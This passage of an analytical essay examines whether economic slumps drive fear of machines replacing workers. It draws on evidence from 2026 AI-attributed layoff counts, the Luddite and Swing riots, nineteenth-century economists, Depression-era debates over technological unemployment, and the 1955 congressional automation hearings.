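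These results are evidence against a general rule that recessions speed up the replacement of workers, but they don't refute the American findings. Graetz and Michaels largely reproduced those findings, and they suggest that American firms may use information technology differently. They also cite research proposing that the decline of unions made it easier for American employers to replace workers in recessions, and that longer unemployment benefits slowed the return to work. The first two explanations are compatible with machines having displaced Americans in recessions, while the third doesn't involve machines.

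### The pandemic and layoffs blamed on AI

The recession of 2020 looks different from the Great Recession. *Labor demand in the time of COVID-19*, a study of online job advertisements and unemployment insurance claims, found that labor demand collapsed in every American state and in nearly all industries and occupations. Leisure, hospitality and non-essential retail were hit hardest. A collapse this broad suggests that firms had lost their customers, not that they were choosing routine jobs to automate. It doesn't rule out automation later. A restaurant that had let its cashiers go, for example, might have reopened with ordering screens.

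For AI, the most widely reported figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 cuts and named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28% (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). They attributed 33% to market and economic conditions. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, blamed the month's increase on both economic conditions and "companies reorganizing around automation and AI" (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

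That is roughly what one would expect if firms automate while they are cutting costs. But in the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160% from the same months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell by 41%. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025, so the total is a poor measure of how much private firms were cutting costs. 2026 also wasn't a slump by the usual measure. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These figures therefore can't show what firms would do with AI in a recession.

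It is also unclear how many of these cuts AI caused. In October employers had blamed it for only 1,265 cuts, about 3% of that month's total. The seventeenfold jump within a month mostly reflects which companies announced cuts and how they explained them, because AI's ability to replace workers did not improve that much in that time. Procter & Gamble, for example, named AI among its reasons for a plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of those jobs may go years from now, and some of the announced cuts may never happen.

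Employers' stated reasons for job cuts may overstate or understate the role of AI. Some employers may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, while others may avoid mentioning it for fear of angering their staff. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, a record for the industry, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its own. But the previous record was 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis, so insurers can cut about as many jobs in a crisis without AI.

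Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour market data did not yet show AI replacing workers at scale. Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour-data company, want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes. This would make their explanations easier to check. If an insurer said that software now handled its simple claims, an outsider could see whether it had stopped hiring people to process them.

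### Fear that rises with unemployment can be accurate

If people fear machines more where unemployment is higher, they may be blaming machines for an ordinary slump, or they may be judging their job prospects correctly. Suppose a pollster had found in 2010 that people in Detroit feared machines more than people in Pittsburgh did. The same machines were on sale in both cities, but Detroit was the kind of place where firms were buying more computers and factory jobs were not coming back, so the greater fear there could have been reasonable.

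To tell whether people saw a real danger or were looking for something to blame, researchers would have to compare people's fears with what was happening to their own kind of job. If Americans judged the danger accurately in the Great Recession, fear of replacement should have risen most among production workers and much less among office workers, whose occupations mostly survived. It should also have risen more in the United States than in countries where routine industries recovered as well as they had from earlier recessions. An equally large rise in those countries would suggest that people were looking for something to blame.

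Workers can also be right to fear automation even if they wrongly blame it for losing their jobs. A car worker laid off in 2009 because sales had collapsed might have mistakenly blamed robots. But if the factory automated his work before it started hiring again, he was still right to fear that a machine would keep him from getting the job back.

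## Did attacks on machines in the nineteenth century follow hard times?

Nobody polled weavers or farm labourers in the early nineteenth century, so the nearest measure of how they felt about machines is how often they attacked them. The largest waves of attacks in England came in hard times. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, links them to the financial crises of 1811 and 1826 and the depressions of 1816 and 1830. But many of the machines broken in those years had been in use for decades, and people fiercely resisted some new machines when trade was good.

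### The Luddites and the slump of 1811

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North, mostly in 1811 and 1812, with scattered attacks until 1816. Britain was at war with Napoleon, who had closed much of Europe to British goods, and in 1811 the United States stopped importing them too. Trade stagnated and employers cut wages, while poor harvests made bread very expensive. Textile workers also had a political grievance, because in 1809, despite mass petitions, Parliament had repealed the law against hiring untrained workers in the woollen trades.

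In Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties, the machine breakers were framework knitters, who made stockings. The knitting frame had been invented about two hundred years earlier. The knitters objected to how employers were using it, and especially to low pay, untrained workers and the cheap stockings made on extra-wide frames. In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold at first only removed wires from the frames and left the wires in churches to put pressure on employers. When employers didn't give in, the knitters destroyed about 60 frames in one night. That November, attackers at nearby Bulwell smashed a manufacturer's wide frames and left his standard ones alone.

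Fear of being replaced fits the Yorkshire Luddites better. They were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by shearing its surface, and they attacked frames that did this mechanically. In Lancashire and Cheshire, rioters attacked power looms, but these attacks merged with food riots and campaigns for political reform. Mokyr and colleagues think historians have greatly exaggerated how much workers' fear of replacement drove these riots, though they accept that the croppers were determined to slow mechanisation.

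### Breaking machines to protect wages

In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called much machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages, had no strike funds, and often rented their frames from the employer. If they stopped work, someone else could take over. Smashing the frames prevented this, and the threat of more damage gave employers a reason to negotiate.

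Hobsbawm concluded that the Midlands attacks of 1811–12 were not aimed at new machinery. He may go slightly too far, because Griffin describes the wide frames as new and says employers used them to replace men with lower-paid women. But the attackers also broke some standard frames whose owners had cut wages.

If Hobsbawm is mostly right, a slump could increase machine breaking because employers cut wages, without making anyone more afraid of machines. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London changed targets over the years, but their aim throughout was to protect their work and wages. They rioted against labour-saving looms in 1675, against people wearing printed cotton in 1719, and against low-paid immigrants in 1736. In the 1760s they wrecked looms again, this time over pay cuts. A historian who counted only broken looms would mistake that wage dispute for fear of machines.

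Hobsbawm also argues that employers tended to introduce machines in prosperous times, when displaced workers could find other jobs. In Lancashire in 1768 and 1769, for example, crowds burned the first spinning jennies, which let one person spin many threads at once, but opposition soon faded because the growing cotton industry needed workers. By the time a slump came, a machine usually had its own workforce and was much harder to remove. An attack during a slump could therefore be a reaction to a machine introduced years earlier, in a boom.

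Some workers resisted machines even when the economy was growing. In 1791, during an expansion that lasted until the financial crisis of 1793, workers in Bradford-upon-Avon, in the West Country, fiercely resisted a manufacturer's attempt to introduce a scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning. Yorkshire workers had accepted the same machine after some early opposition, because scribbling was only one of several tasks each of them did. In the West Country it was a specialist's whole trade, and workers there evidently saw the machine as a threat to their living.

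### The Swing riots and the threshing machine

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rural workers burned barns, demanded higher wages and sent farmers threatening letters, some signed "Swing". In the second half of 1830 alone, they attacked 514 threshing machines.

Threshing separates grain from its husk. Labourers had always done it by hand in the winter, when farms had little other work, and it provided up to half of their winter income. With a horse-powered machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much as by hand, and with a water-powered one about ten times as much.

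Farmers had been buying threshing machines in growing numbers since about 1810, and West Sussex had its first one nearly forty years before the riots of 1830. But the riots came in a year of depression, bad weather and a poor harvest. Revolutions in France and Belgium also encouraged protest, as did a Kent court that gave the first machine breakers only four days in prison.

In *Rage against the Machines*, the economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to find out how much the machines themselves mattered. They identified parishes with threshing machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, often for farm sales, and from agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

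This difference doesn't prove that the machines caused riots. Parishes with machines may have differed from the rest in other ways, and farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers seemed likely to riot, which would hide part of the effect. To get around these problems, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers found hard to grow on heavy clay. Farmers on clay therefore had less reason to buy a machine, however likely their workers were to riot. If parishes with less clay had more riots, and soil affected riots only through the machines, then the machines must have caused the extra riots.

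Parishes with only heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than parishes with none, after adjusting for region, population and other differences. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.5 riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth's estimates are between 6.4 and 6.6.

The effect of each real machine was probably much smaller, because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of those. If about one in nine machines were recorded everywhere, the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

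The method also assumes that clay had no other connection with unrest in 1830. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with more clay had been no calmer than others before 1830 and spent similar amounts on poor relief. But even without machines, the poor harvest of 1830 might have hurt labourers more in wheat-growing parishes, and data from earlier years can't rule that out.

Because the study compares parishes during the same bad years, it can't show how many riots the machines would have caused in a boom, but it makes it hard to treat them as a minor cause. Mokyr and colleagues argued in 2015 that the Swing rioters were as hostile to cheap Irish labour as to threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth didn't have enough data to account for Irish immigration, but that immigration would explain their results only if Irish workers had gone mainly to parishes with little clay.

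### Machines caused less unrest where other work was nearby

Caprettini and Voth also examined whether the local economy changed the effect of the machines. They divided the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. Parishes with more machines had more riots in both halves, but the relationship was only a third as strong in the half closer to industry. A labourer there who lost his winter threshing had a better chance of finding other work.

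This suggests that machines and the local economy acted together, because machines were more strongly associated with riots far from towns than near them, and still made a difference among parishes equally far from a town. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, turning shared land into private farmland and leaving labourers with nowhere to keep a cow or a few sheep.

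The evidence for these differences is weaker than the evidence that machines caused riots. The soil method doesn't work well on each half of the parishes separately, so Caprettini and Voth relied on simple associations, and they call the results suggestive. The closer half included parishes as far as 74 kilometres from a manufacturing centre, so many labourers would have had to move to work in one. If the angriest labourers left, there would have been fewer riots even if people feared the machines just as much.

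Distance from a factory town is also a lasting feature of a place, not a downturn. But a slump that closed the factories would have left labourers near towns with little more alternative work than those far away. If other work did keep labourers from rioting, the same threshing machines should have caused more unrest in a slump than in a boom.

### Riots are a poor record of what most people thought

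Riots reflect the feelings of people who could organise and were willing to risk prison. The croppers were unusually well organised, and workers in quieter trades may have been just as worried. Almost all machine breakers were men, although spinning machines had replaced a lot of women's work.

Many people who didn't riot sympathised with those who did. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a single Luddite. In 1830 some farmers in Wiltshire put their threshing machines outside for the rioters to destroy, and magistrates in several places advised farmers to stop using them. Some of these people may have disliked the machines, while others were probably afraid that rioters would burn down their barns.

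Calm years are harder to interpret, because few people wrote down threats or grumbling that came to nothing. Griffin suspects that the surviving cases are a small part of a much wider hostility. Severe punishment may also have kept people quiet. After the Swing riots, the authorities executed 19 people and transported 505 to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania. Few machines were left to attack, since in many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until the 1840s. The lack of attacks in the years before then therefore does not show that labourers had accepted the machines.

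### Economists debated the "machinery question"

Educated people argued about machines in print, so their opinions are easier to follow. The historian Maxine Berg, in *The Machinery Question and the Making of Political Economy* (1980), treated machine breaking as part of a national debate from 1815 to 1848 about the effects of machinery. Küsters and Schneider found that the phrase "machinery question" was rare in books of the time. Economists associate it mainly with David Ricardo.

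Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* he wrote that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to labourers. He assumed that employers paid wages out of a limited fund of capital, so money they spent on machines was no longer available for workers. A manufacturer who has £10,000 for wages and spends £3,000 of it on building a machine has only £7,000 left to pay workers, even if the machine increases his profits. Ricardo thought this would happen only in rather special conditions, and that higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labour.

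He changed his mind during the long agricultural depression that followed the Napoleonic Wars, but his argument doesn't depend on a slump. Thomas Mortimer had already expressed the same worry in 1772, when he wrote that he hoped never to see machines such as sawmills because they would take work from thousands of people.

William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the period, took different views of machinery in two slumps, so hard times evidently didn't push his opinions in a consistent direction. In the depression of 1816 he told the Luddites that there could be no solid objection to machinery, because employers would use the wages they saved to hire people elsewhere. After the Swing riots he argued that farmers would do better to pay idle labourers to thresh by hand.

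Working-class leaders often complained about the long hours in factories. Mokyr and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that these leaders mainly feared a lack of work.

### An American inquiry into the depression of the 1880s

Economists had largely lost interest in the machinery question by the late nineteenth century, but a depression brought it back to official attention in the United States. The Bureau of Labor's first *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Labor* (1886) was about industrial depressions, and the commissioner, Carroll Wright, counted the displacement of workers by machinery among their causes.

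*America's Workmen*, a newspaper summary from March 1886, gives Wright's estimate that nearly a million people were unemployed in 1885, during a depression that began early in 1882. He calculated that their lost spending cost the country's trade $300 million a year. Besides machines, he blamed immigration and imported contract labour, which he said lowered wages.

In *Industrial Evolution of the United States* (1895), Wright explained how machines could contribute to a depression. Displaced workers had less to spend, he wrote, which helped cripple "the consuming power of the community". Many of his examples came from the 1886 report. One broom manufacturer had cut its skilled workforce from seventeen to nine while more than doubling its output. At a farm implement factory, 600 men with machines did work that would have required 2,145 men without them.

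Wright counted the difference, 1,545 men, as a loss of labour. But without the machines the implements would have cost more and the factory would probably have sold fewer, so many of those jobs might never have existed. Some of the changes also took decades. A Philadelphia shoe manufacturer described the effects of thirty years of new machinery, which can't by themselves explain why a depression began in 1882.

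The depression gave the government a reason to count the workers whom machines had displaced, but it didn't turn Wright against machinery. He thought machinery should be called "labor-making" rather than "labor-saving", and he wrote that "all men of sound minds" admitted its permanent benefits.

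## Did the Great Depression create the fear of technological unemployment?

The Depression greatly intensified the argument about machines and jobs but did not start it. Americans were already having it two years before Wall Street crashed in October 1929. The table lists the main events alongside yearly unemployment rates estimated by the economist Stanley Lebergott. He counted people in government work-relief jobs as unemployed, so his rates for the later 1930s are higher than they would be under today's rules.

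| Year | Unemployment | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 3.3% | Labor secretary James Davis speaks about workers displaced by machines |
| 1928 | 4.2% | Researchers trace factory workers who lost their jobs to new methods |
| 1929 | 3.2% | The stock market crashes in October |
| 1930 | 8.7% | Keynes publishes his essay on the economic future |
| 1931 | 15.9% | President Hoover's advisers report on technological unemployment |
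| 1932 | 23.6% | Technocracy becomes a national craze |
| 1933 | 24.9% | The Senate passes a bill for a 30-hour week |
| 1934 | 21.7% | Industry codes limit working hours and, in some trades, machines |
| 1935 | 20.1% | The Supreme Court strikes down the codes |
| 1936 | 16.9% | Federal researchers study new machines and joblessness |
| 1937 | 14.3% | A federal committee reports on technological trends |
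| 1938 | 19.0% | Congress passes a law on working hours |
| 1939 | 17.2% | War begins in Europe |
| 1940 | 14.6% | A senator proposes taxing employers who use little labour |
| 1941 | 9.9% | The United States enters the war |
| 1942 | 4.7% | War production expands |

### The worry began before the crash

In a 1927 speech, Davis, who had started his working life at an iron furnace, asked whether machines were creating "a permanent jobless class". He described a bottle machine that let one worker do what 41 had done by hand. He had also watched the start of a new sheet-rolling process the week before, with six times the capacity of the old one. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints the speech at length.

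Davis also insisted that he was not an alarmist. He argued that new industries had always absorbed displaced workers in the long run, but that machines were now arriving faster than new industries. He wanted help for people who lost their jobs, but no limits on the machines.

Other warnings soon followed. In February 1928, the New York Times ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*. *The new industrial revolution and wages* records that Davis sounded gloomier that year, when he told a group of engineers about "growing lines of job-seekers". A national survey of economic changes, published in 1929, also identified technological unemployment as a problem needing continuing attention. *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, by Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, dates the American economists' debate on the subject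 to 1928–1933.

The economist Harry Jerome recalls in *Mechanization in Industry* (1934) that his project began as a study of whether machines could make up for a shortage of workers, because Congress had just restricted immigration. By the end of the 1920s, while he was still working on it, people were worried about a surplus of workers instead. He writes that the term "technological unemployment" came into use while industry was still fairly active.

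The slump of 1920–21 makes it harder to argue that downturns create this fear by themselves. It was severe, and Lebergott estimates that unemployment was nearly 12% in 1921. Yet Jerome recalls that the main labour question during the recovery was whether there would be enough workers.

### Factory jobs were scarce even in the boom

The late 1920s were not uniformly prosperous. A mild recession officially lasted from October 1926 to November 1927, and Davis spoke during it. Unemployment more than doubled between 1926 and 1928, though only from about 2% to about 4%.

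The national rate also included farmers, shopkeepers and office staff, and conditions were worse for factory workers. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main union organisation, told Congress in a hearing titled *Unemployment in the United States* that manufacturing output had risen by 42% between 1919 and 1929, while the number of wage earners had fallen by 7%, or 585,000. Output per worker had therefore risen by 53% in ten years, compared with 11% in the previous twenty.

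In June 1929, when industrial production reached a record, 9% of the American Federation of Labor's members were out of work. The federation had begun collecting monthly reports from unions in 24 industrial centres after local branches kept complaining of unemployment in the summer of 1927. Unions had an interest in drawing attention to joblessness, and their members were concentrated in particular trades. But the Marxist writer Lewis Corey, using other data in *The Decline of American Capitalism*, reached a similar figure of 9.5% for 1927–29 among workers in manufacturing, coal mining, railroads and building.

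Workers were also changing industries more often. The economist Frederick Mills estimated how many manufacturing employees had to leave their industry because it was shrinking. The figure was about 21 in every thousand over a five-year period before the First World War, and 49 in every thousand over a two-year period between 1923 and 1929.

These figures suggest that the fear of the late 1920s had a real cause that was not mainly a recession. Aaron Benanav argues that theories of automation spread when economies create too few jobs. His argument fits factory workers in these years quite well, but the country as a whole less well, because shops, garages, hotels and offices were hiring.

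### How long displaced workers stayed out of work

Three research projects followed workers who had lost their jobs to new methods. Ewan Clague, a labour economist, describes all three in a memorandum in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931). Isador Lubin studied about 750 workers from many industries in Baltimore, Worcester and Chicago. Robert Myers studied more than 500 skilled cutters who had lost jobs in Chicago's clothing industry between 1922 and 1926. Clague and W. J. Couper studied about 1,200 rubber workers after two Connecticut factories shut in 1929.

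The AFL summarised Lubin's results for Congress in *Unemployment in the United States*. Among the workers who had found new jobs, only 11.5% had done so within a month. More than 60% had been out of work for over three months, and 32% for six months or more. Most had to change trades. Former clothing cutters were working as petrol station attendants and night watchmen, and a skilled welding machine operator had become a farm hand. Few of the men over 45 had found any work.

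Many also took pay cuts. In *The Effects of Mechanization* (1934), a chapter of the same book, Jerome reports that 46% of the re-employed workers in Lubin's study earned at least as much as before. The figure was about 54% in Myers's study and lower in Clague and Couper's, especially for women. The timing was worse for the rubber workers, because many were probably still looking for jobs when the Depression began.

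None of the three projects, as Jerome and Clague describe them, compared the displaced workers with people who lost jobs for other reasons. A man dismissed because his employer went bankrupt might have taken just as long to find work. Still, waits of several months in 1928, when national unemployment was about 4%, show that displaced workers had good reason to worry before the Depression.

David Weintraub, another economist, calculated that for every 100 workers employed across all manufacturing in 1920, higher output per worker had eliminated the need for 32 by 1929, while growing output had created work for 27. When no recession interfered, factories took about a year and a half to hire as many workers as they had displaced, though not necessarily the same people.

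Jerome concluded that machines often caused temporary unemployment, but he found no convincing evidence that they created an ever-larger group of permanently jobless people. He added that temporary unemployment can still raise the total permanently. If machines displace 100,000 workers every year and each takes 18 months to find a job, about 150,000 people will be out of work at any time, although the individuals keep changing. (The numbers are invented.)

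### The Depression turned worry into alarm

After 1929, Jerome writes, "the pendulum swung back". People had perhaps understated the harm machines did, but now they emphasised it sharply and may have exaggerated it.

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment caused by finding ways to save labour faster than new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected that within a hundred years people might need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Most of the essay argues cheerfully against the pessimism of the slump, though it is now famous for its mention of technological unemployment. Britain also had high unemployment well before 1930. By Corey's figures, it averaged 12% between the end of the First World War and 1929, up from 5% before the war.

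President Herbert Hoover appointed a committee in August 1930 to improve unemployment statistics, and in October he asked it to consider technological unemployment as well. The committee recommended an additional $200,000 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, partly to trace displaced workers and learn how long they took to find jobs.

The most dramatic episode was Technocracy, a movement led by Howard Scott. He and his colleagues, who were gathering figures on energy and output at Columbia University, claimed that machines had made the price system unworkable. They wanted engineers to run the economy and units of energy to replace money. Newspapers and magazines covered them intensely in late 1932. In January 1933 the university cut its ties with Scott amid doubts about his figures and credentials, and the craze soon collapsed.

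Public interest in Technocracy faded while unemployment was still close to its peak of about 25%. High unemployment may have helped the idea spread, but it wasn't enough to keep the idea popular. This fits Shiller's account of stories as epidemics, which fade when there are few new people left to convince, better than it fits the view that fear rises and falls with the job market.

Early in 1933, a committee appointed by Hoover published *Recent Social Trends*, a huge survey of American life. One of its main themes was that inventions were changing society faster than institutions could adapt. The report came out in the worst winter of the Depression, but Hoover had appointed the committee in the autumn of 1929, when the economy was near its peak, so the slump alone cannot explain the report's focus on invention.

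President Franklin Roosevelt also worried about technological unemployment, and some people called for a "science holiday" to relieve it, according to Perspectives Daily (2017). The historian Amy Sue Bix traces the public debate in *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?* (2000), with separate chapters on the government, unions, popular culture and the business community's defence of machines. Extracts from the book on the website Econlib describe local people's outrage at a public works contractor who finished a road with $75,000 worth of machinery and eight men, when a similar site nearby employed forty men with shovels.

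These people may not have believed that machines had caused the Depression. But when relief work was the only work available, a steam shovel plainly took jobs from the people who needed them, even though few of them would have wanted to dig the road by hand in a boom.

Americans remained divided over whether machines caused lasting unemployment, even in the worst years of the Depression. In March 1933, *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, dismissed the possibility of a permanent shortage of jobs. A year later, Corey argued that American capitalism had begun to displace workers permanently. In a newspaper feature, Owen (1937) wrote that people blamed the machine for unemployment and praised it for the country's economic supremacy "with equal fervor".

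### How much of the unemployment did machines cause?

The collapse in demand made it very hard to tell how much unemployment machines had caused. Clague thought it would be "foolhardy" to start a study of technological unemployment in the middle of the Depression. He explained that firms may dismiss workers long after installing the machines that replace them, so the unemployment can look like an ordinary result of the slump. On this argument, people could underestimate the role of machines as easily as exaggerate it.

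Machinery manufacturers pointed out that hardly anyone was buying their products. In *Machine Tools*, a statement for the American Society of Tool Engineers, Younger (1939) noted that many machine-tool shops had virtually closed after 1930. "You cannot displace men by machines which never were built," he wrote. Younger was defending his own industry, and his argument doesn't cover machines that factories installed in the 1920s. But it counts against the idea that a wave of new machinery was prolonging the Depression.

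According to Bix, Meredith Givens, an economist who had advised Hoover's committee, estimated that mechanisation might explain at most 10% to 15% of joblessness. He blamed the rest on "idle machines rather than the busy machines". If his estimate held in 1933, when unemployment was 24.9%, mechanisation accounted for roughly 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points, a small share of the total but about as much as the entire unemployment rate of 1929.

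Some of the more alarming figures had the same weakness as Carroll Wright's earlier ones. They counted the extra workers an industry would have needed with its old methods, not the jobs it had lost. Jerome calls this "constructive" displacement. For the tyre industry between 1922 and 1929, the estimate was 35,888 workers based on 1929 output, but 13,215 based on the much smaller output of 1922. The telephone company Bell had about 25,000 more operators in 1930 than in 1921, and would have needed another 69,000 without dial telephones and other improvements.

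In the later 1930s the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the main federal relief agency, ran a large research programme on industrial change and unemployment. One of its reports, WPA (1940), covers Brazil, Indiana, where more than a third of people able to work were unemployed in 1936. Average employment in the town's clay-products plants fell from 1,565 in 1929 to 162 in 1933, and recovered only to 282 by 1935. A 90% fall in four years was probably due much more to lost customers than to new machinery. But the town had been losing jobs since long before 1929, so the Depression was not the only cause of its job losses.

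### Pollsters arrived late and asked about other things

Nobody measured how many Americans feared machines when unemployment was at its highest. Elmo Roper began regular national surveys for Fortune magazine only in July 1935. Gallup followed that October, according to Gallup's *Gloomy Outlook During the Great Depression* (2019). Over the next ten years, pollsters ran more than 400 national surveys, many of them about jobs and the economy.

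The best-known poll results concern what the government should do. In April 1937, about two-thirds of Gallup's respondents thought the government should hold a national census to count the unemployed. *How much government do Americans want* (1939), which reports a survey for Fortune, found that 61% of respondents in June 1939 wanted the government to make sure everyone who wanted a job had one. Neither question mentions machines. The obvious place to look for one that does is *Public opinion* (Cantril and Strunk, 1951), which collects results from 23 polling organisations in 16 countries between 1935 and 1946.

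Even with a good question, polls would have missed many of the people most affected. Gallup's early samples were heavily male, relatively well off and overwhelmingly white, according to the Pew Research Center. Bix describes a cotton planter who bought tractors and cultivators and then got rid of 130 of his 160 sharecropping families. Pollsters in the 1930s were unlikely to interview any of those families.

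The closest thing to a mass survey is the census of April 1930, which asked jobless people why they were out of work. Younger notes that of the 3,633,896 people who reported being unemployed, only 10,651, or about 0.3%, named the introduction of machinery. Jerome gives a broader category, "industrial policy", which combined the introduction of machines with other decisions by employers. It covered 113,573 people, or less than 4% of those who had no job or were on unpaid layoff.

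The census answers are a poor measure of how many jobs were lost to machines, because more than a third of the unemployed gave reasons such as "no work", and Clague called the worker "a very poor judge" of why he had lost his job. The answers are more useful as a record of what people blamed, and six months after the crash, very few unemployed Americans blamed a machine for their own situation. Some may have done so later, or may have blamed machines for unemployment in general, but the evidence for public panic comes mostly from politicians, experts, union leaders and newspapers.

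### Shorter hours, limits on machines and machine taxes

Proposals for dealing with displaced workers predated the Depression. In 1927, The New Republic's *Essay Labor Response to Machines 1927* described an arrangement in which machines came in only as fast as a growing industry could absorb the workers they displaced, while labour exchanges and unemployment pay supported the rest. The AFL later asked Congress for shorter hours, higher wages, federal employment agencies and advice for workers whose trades had disappeared.

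The proposal to shorten working hours came closest to bringing about a drastic change. In April 1933 the Senate passed a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama that would have barred from interstate trade any goods made by people who worked more than 30 hours a week. The idea was attractive because a factory that needed 4,000 hours of labour a week could employ 133 people for 30 hours each instead of 100 people for 40. But if weekly pay stayed the same, each hour of labour would cost a third more, giving employers a strong reason to buy more machines.

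Roosevelt's administration opposed the bill and replaced it with the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which each industry wrote a code on hours, wages and competition. Some codes limited machinery directly. The cotton textile code allowed mills to run their machines for no more than two 40-hour shifts a week. The main purpose of this limit was to stop mills from producing more cloth than they could sell, so it is weak evidence of a fear of machines. The Supreme Court ended the codes in 1935.

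A tax on machines never became law. Küsters and Schneider note that Gregory Woirol, who has written the main history of the economists' debate, also wrote a separate article about the people who proposed such taxes. In 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming put forward a bill to tax employers who used relatively little labour and reward those who used more. The idea lost its urgency once employers were short of workers.

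The lasting result was a moderate law, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which required many employers to pay extra for work beyond 44 hours a week, a limit that fell to 40 by 1940. The law survived the return of full employment, perhaps because workers liked shorter hours whether or not they feared machines.

Even the unions rarely asked for a ban on machines. In January 1939, with unemployment still around 17%, AFL president William Green said the federation did not oppose new machine tools or processes. He wanted employers to plan for displaced workers before making these changes.

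### War ended the argument before it ended unemployment

In January 1940 Roosevelt was still telling Congress that the country had to find jobs "faster than invention can take them away". But Bix finds that the international crisis had already started to change how Americans saw machines by that year. As the country came to need weapons, Americans began to value the labour-saving equipment they had seen as a threat when there were too many workers.

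Unemployment was still 14.6% in 1940 by Lebergott's estimate. If the fear of technological unemployment could end only when jobs returned, it should have lasted until about 1942. Attitudes seem to have started changing earlier, which suggests that the purpose of the machines mattered as well as the number of jobs. The war then removed most of the remaining reasons for the fear. Millions of men joined the armed forces, factories could not find enough workers, and unemployment fell below 2% in 1943.

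Economists lost interest too. In his later theory, Keynes blamed mass unemployment on too little spending, and his followers saw little need to explain it by machines. Woirol, quoted in EconoSpeak (2014), dates a new consensus in the theoretical literature to the mid to late 1940s.

The start of this wave of fear is better evidence than its end. Davis, the New York Times and the AFL all raised the alarm before the crash, which supports Frey's view that the Depression amplified the fear rather than creating or reviving it. Without polls, it is uncertain how much the Depression amplified the fear among ordinary people. It is also unclear how much the worry of 1927–29 would have grown if the boom had lasted longer, since factories were already producing more with fewer workers.

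Several things could explain why the wave of fear ended, because within about two years the war brought jobs, a labour shortage and a new use for machines. If jobs alone had ended the fear, it should not have returned during the prosperous decades that followed.

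## Why did fear of automation grow in the prosperous 1950s and 1960s?

Within about ten years of the end of World War II, Americans began to worry again that machines would take their jobs. The period was prosperous, but unemployment rose gradually through the 1950s, and much of the strongest alarm about automation came in the early 1960s, after two recessions close together. The table lists the main events and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual unemployment rates.

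| Year | Unemployment | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 2.9% | The Korean War ends and a recession begins |
| 1955 | 4.4% | Congress holds hearings on automation |
| 1957 | 4.3% | A recession begins in August |
| 1958 | 6.8% | The recession ends in April |
| 1960 | 5.5% | Another recession begins; Kennedy warns of automation's "dark menace" |
| 1961 | 6.7% | The recession ends in February; Kennedy proposes a retraining programme |
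| 1962 | 5.5% | Congress passes the retraining law |
| 1964 | 5.2% | Congress cuts taxes; the Triple Revolution memorandum appears |
| 1965 | 4.5% | The United States sends combat troops to Vietnam |
| 1966 | 3.8% | The National Commission publishes its report |
| 1967 | 3.8% | Eva Mueller surveys workers about machine change |

### Congress studied automation during a boom

In 1955 the word "automation" was still too new to appear in standard dictionaries. Ford had recently replaced an engine assembly line with automatic equipment that performed more than 500 operations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century*. Electronic computers were also starting to take over office work.

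In 1955 a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report held nine days of hearings on automation, the first in Congress. Its report, *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), notes that automation was arriving at a time of high employment and prosperity. None of the witnesses opposed it, including Walter Reuther, head of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation. Union leaders mostly expected shorter working weeks, while some industrialists expected a shortage of labour.

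The subcommittee worried most about a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers. Witnesses said the Soviet Union was producing engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States. The subcommittee also worried about older workers with outdated skills and about towns such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the railways' switch to diesel engines had contributed to lasting unemployment. But it proposed no major economic legislation, because it thought the best protection for displaced workers was a thriving economy in which they could find other jobs.

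The hearings are therefore better evidence of interest in automation than of fear. They do suggest that people pay attention to new machines even when work is not scarce. The subcommittee also predicted that a significant recession might "greatly magnify" the pain of adjusting to automation, a prediction that later events could test.

### Unemployment stayed high after two recessions

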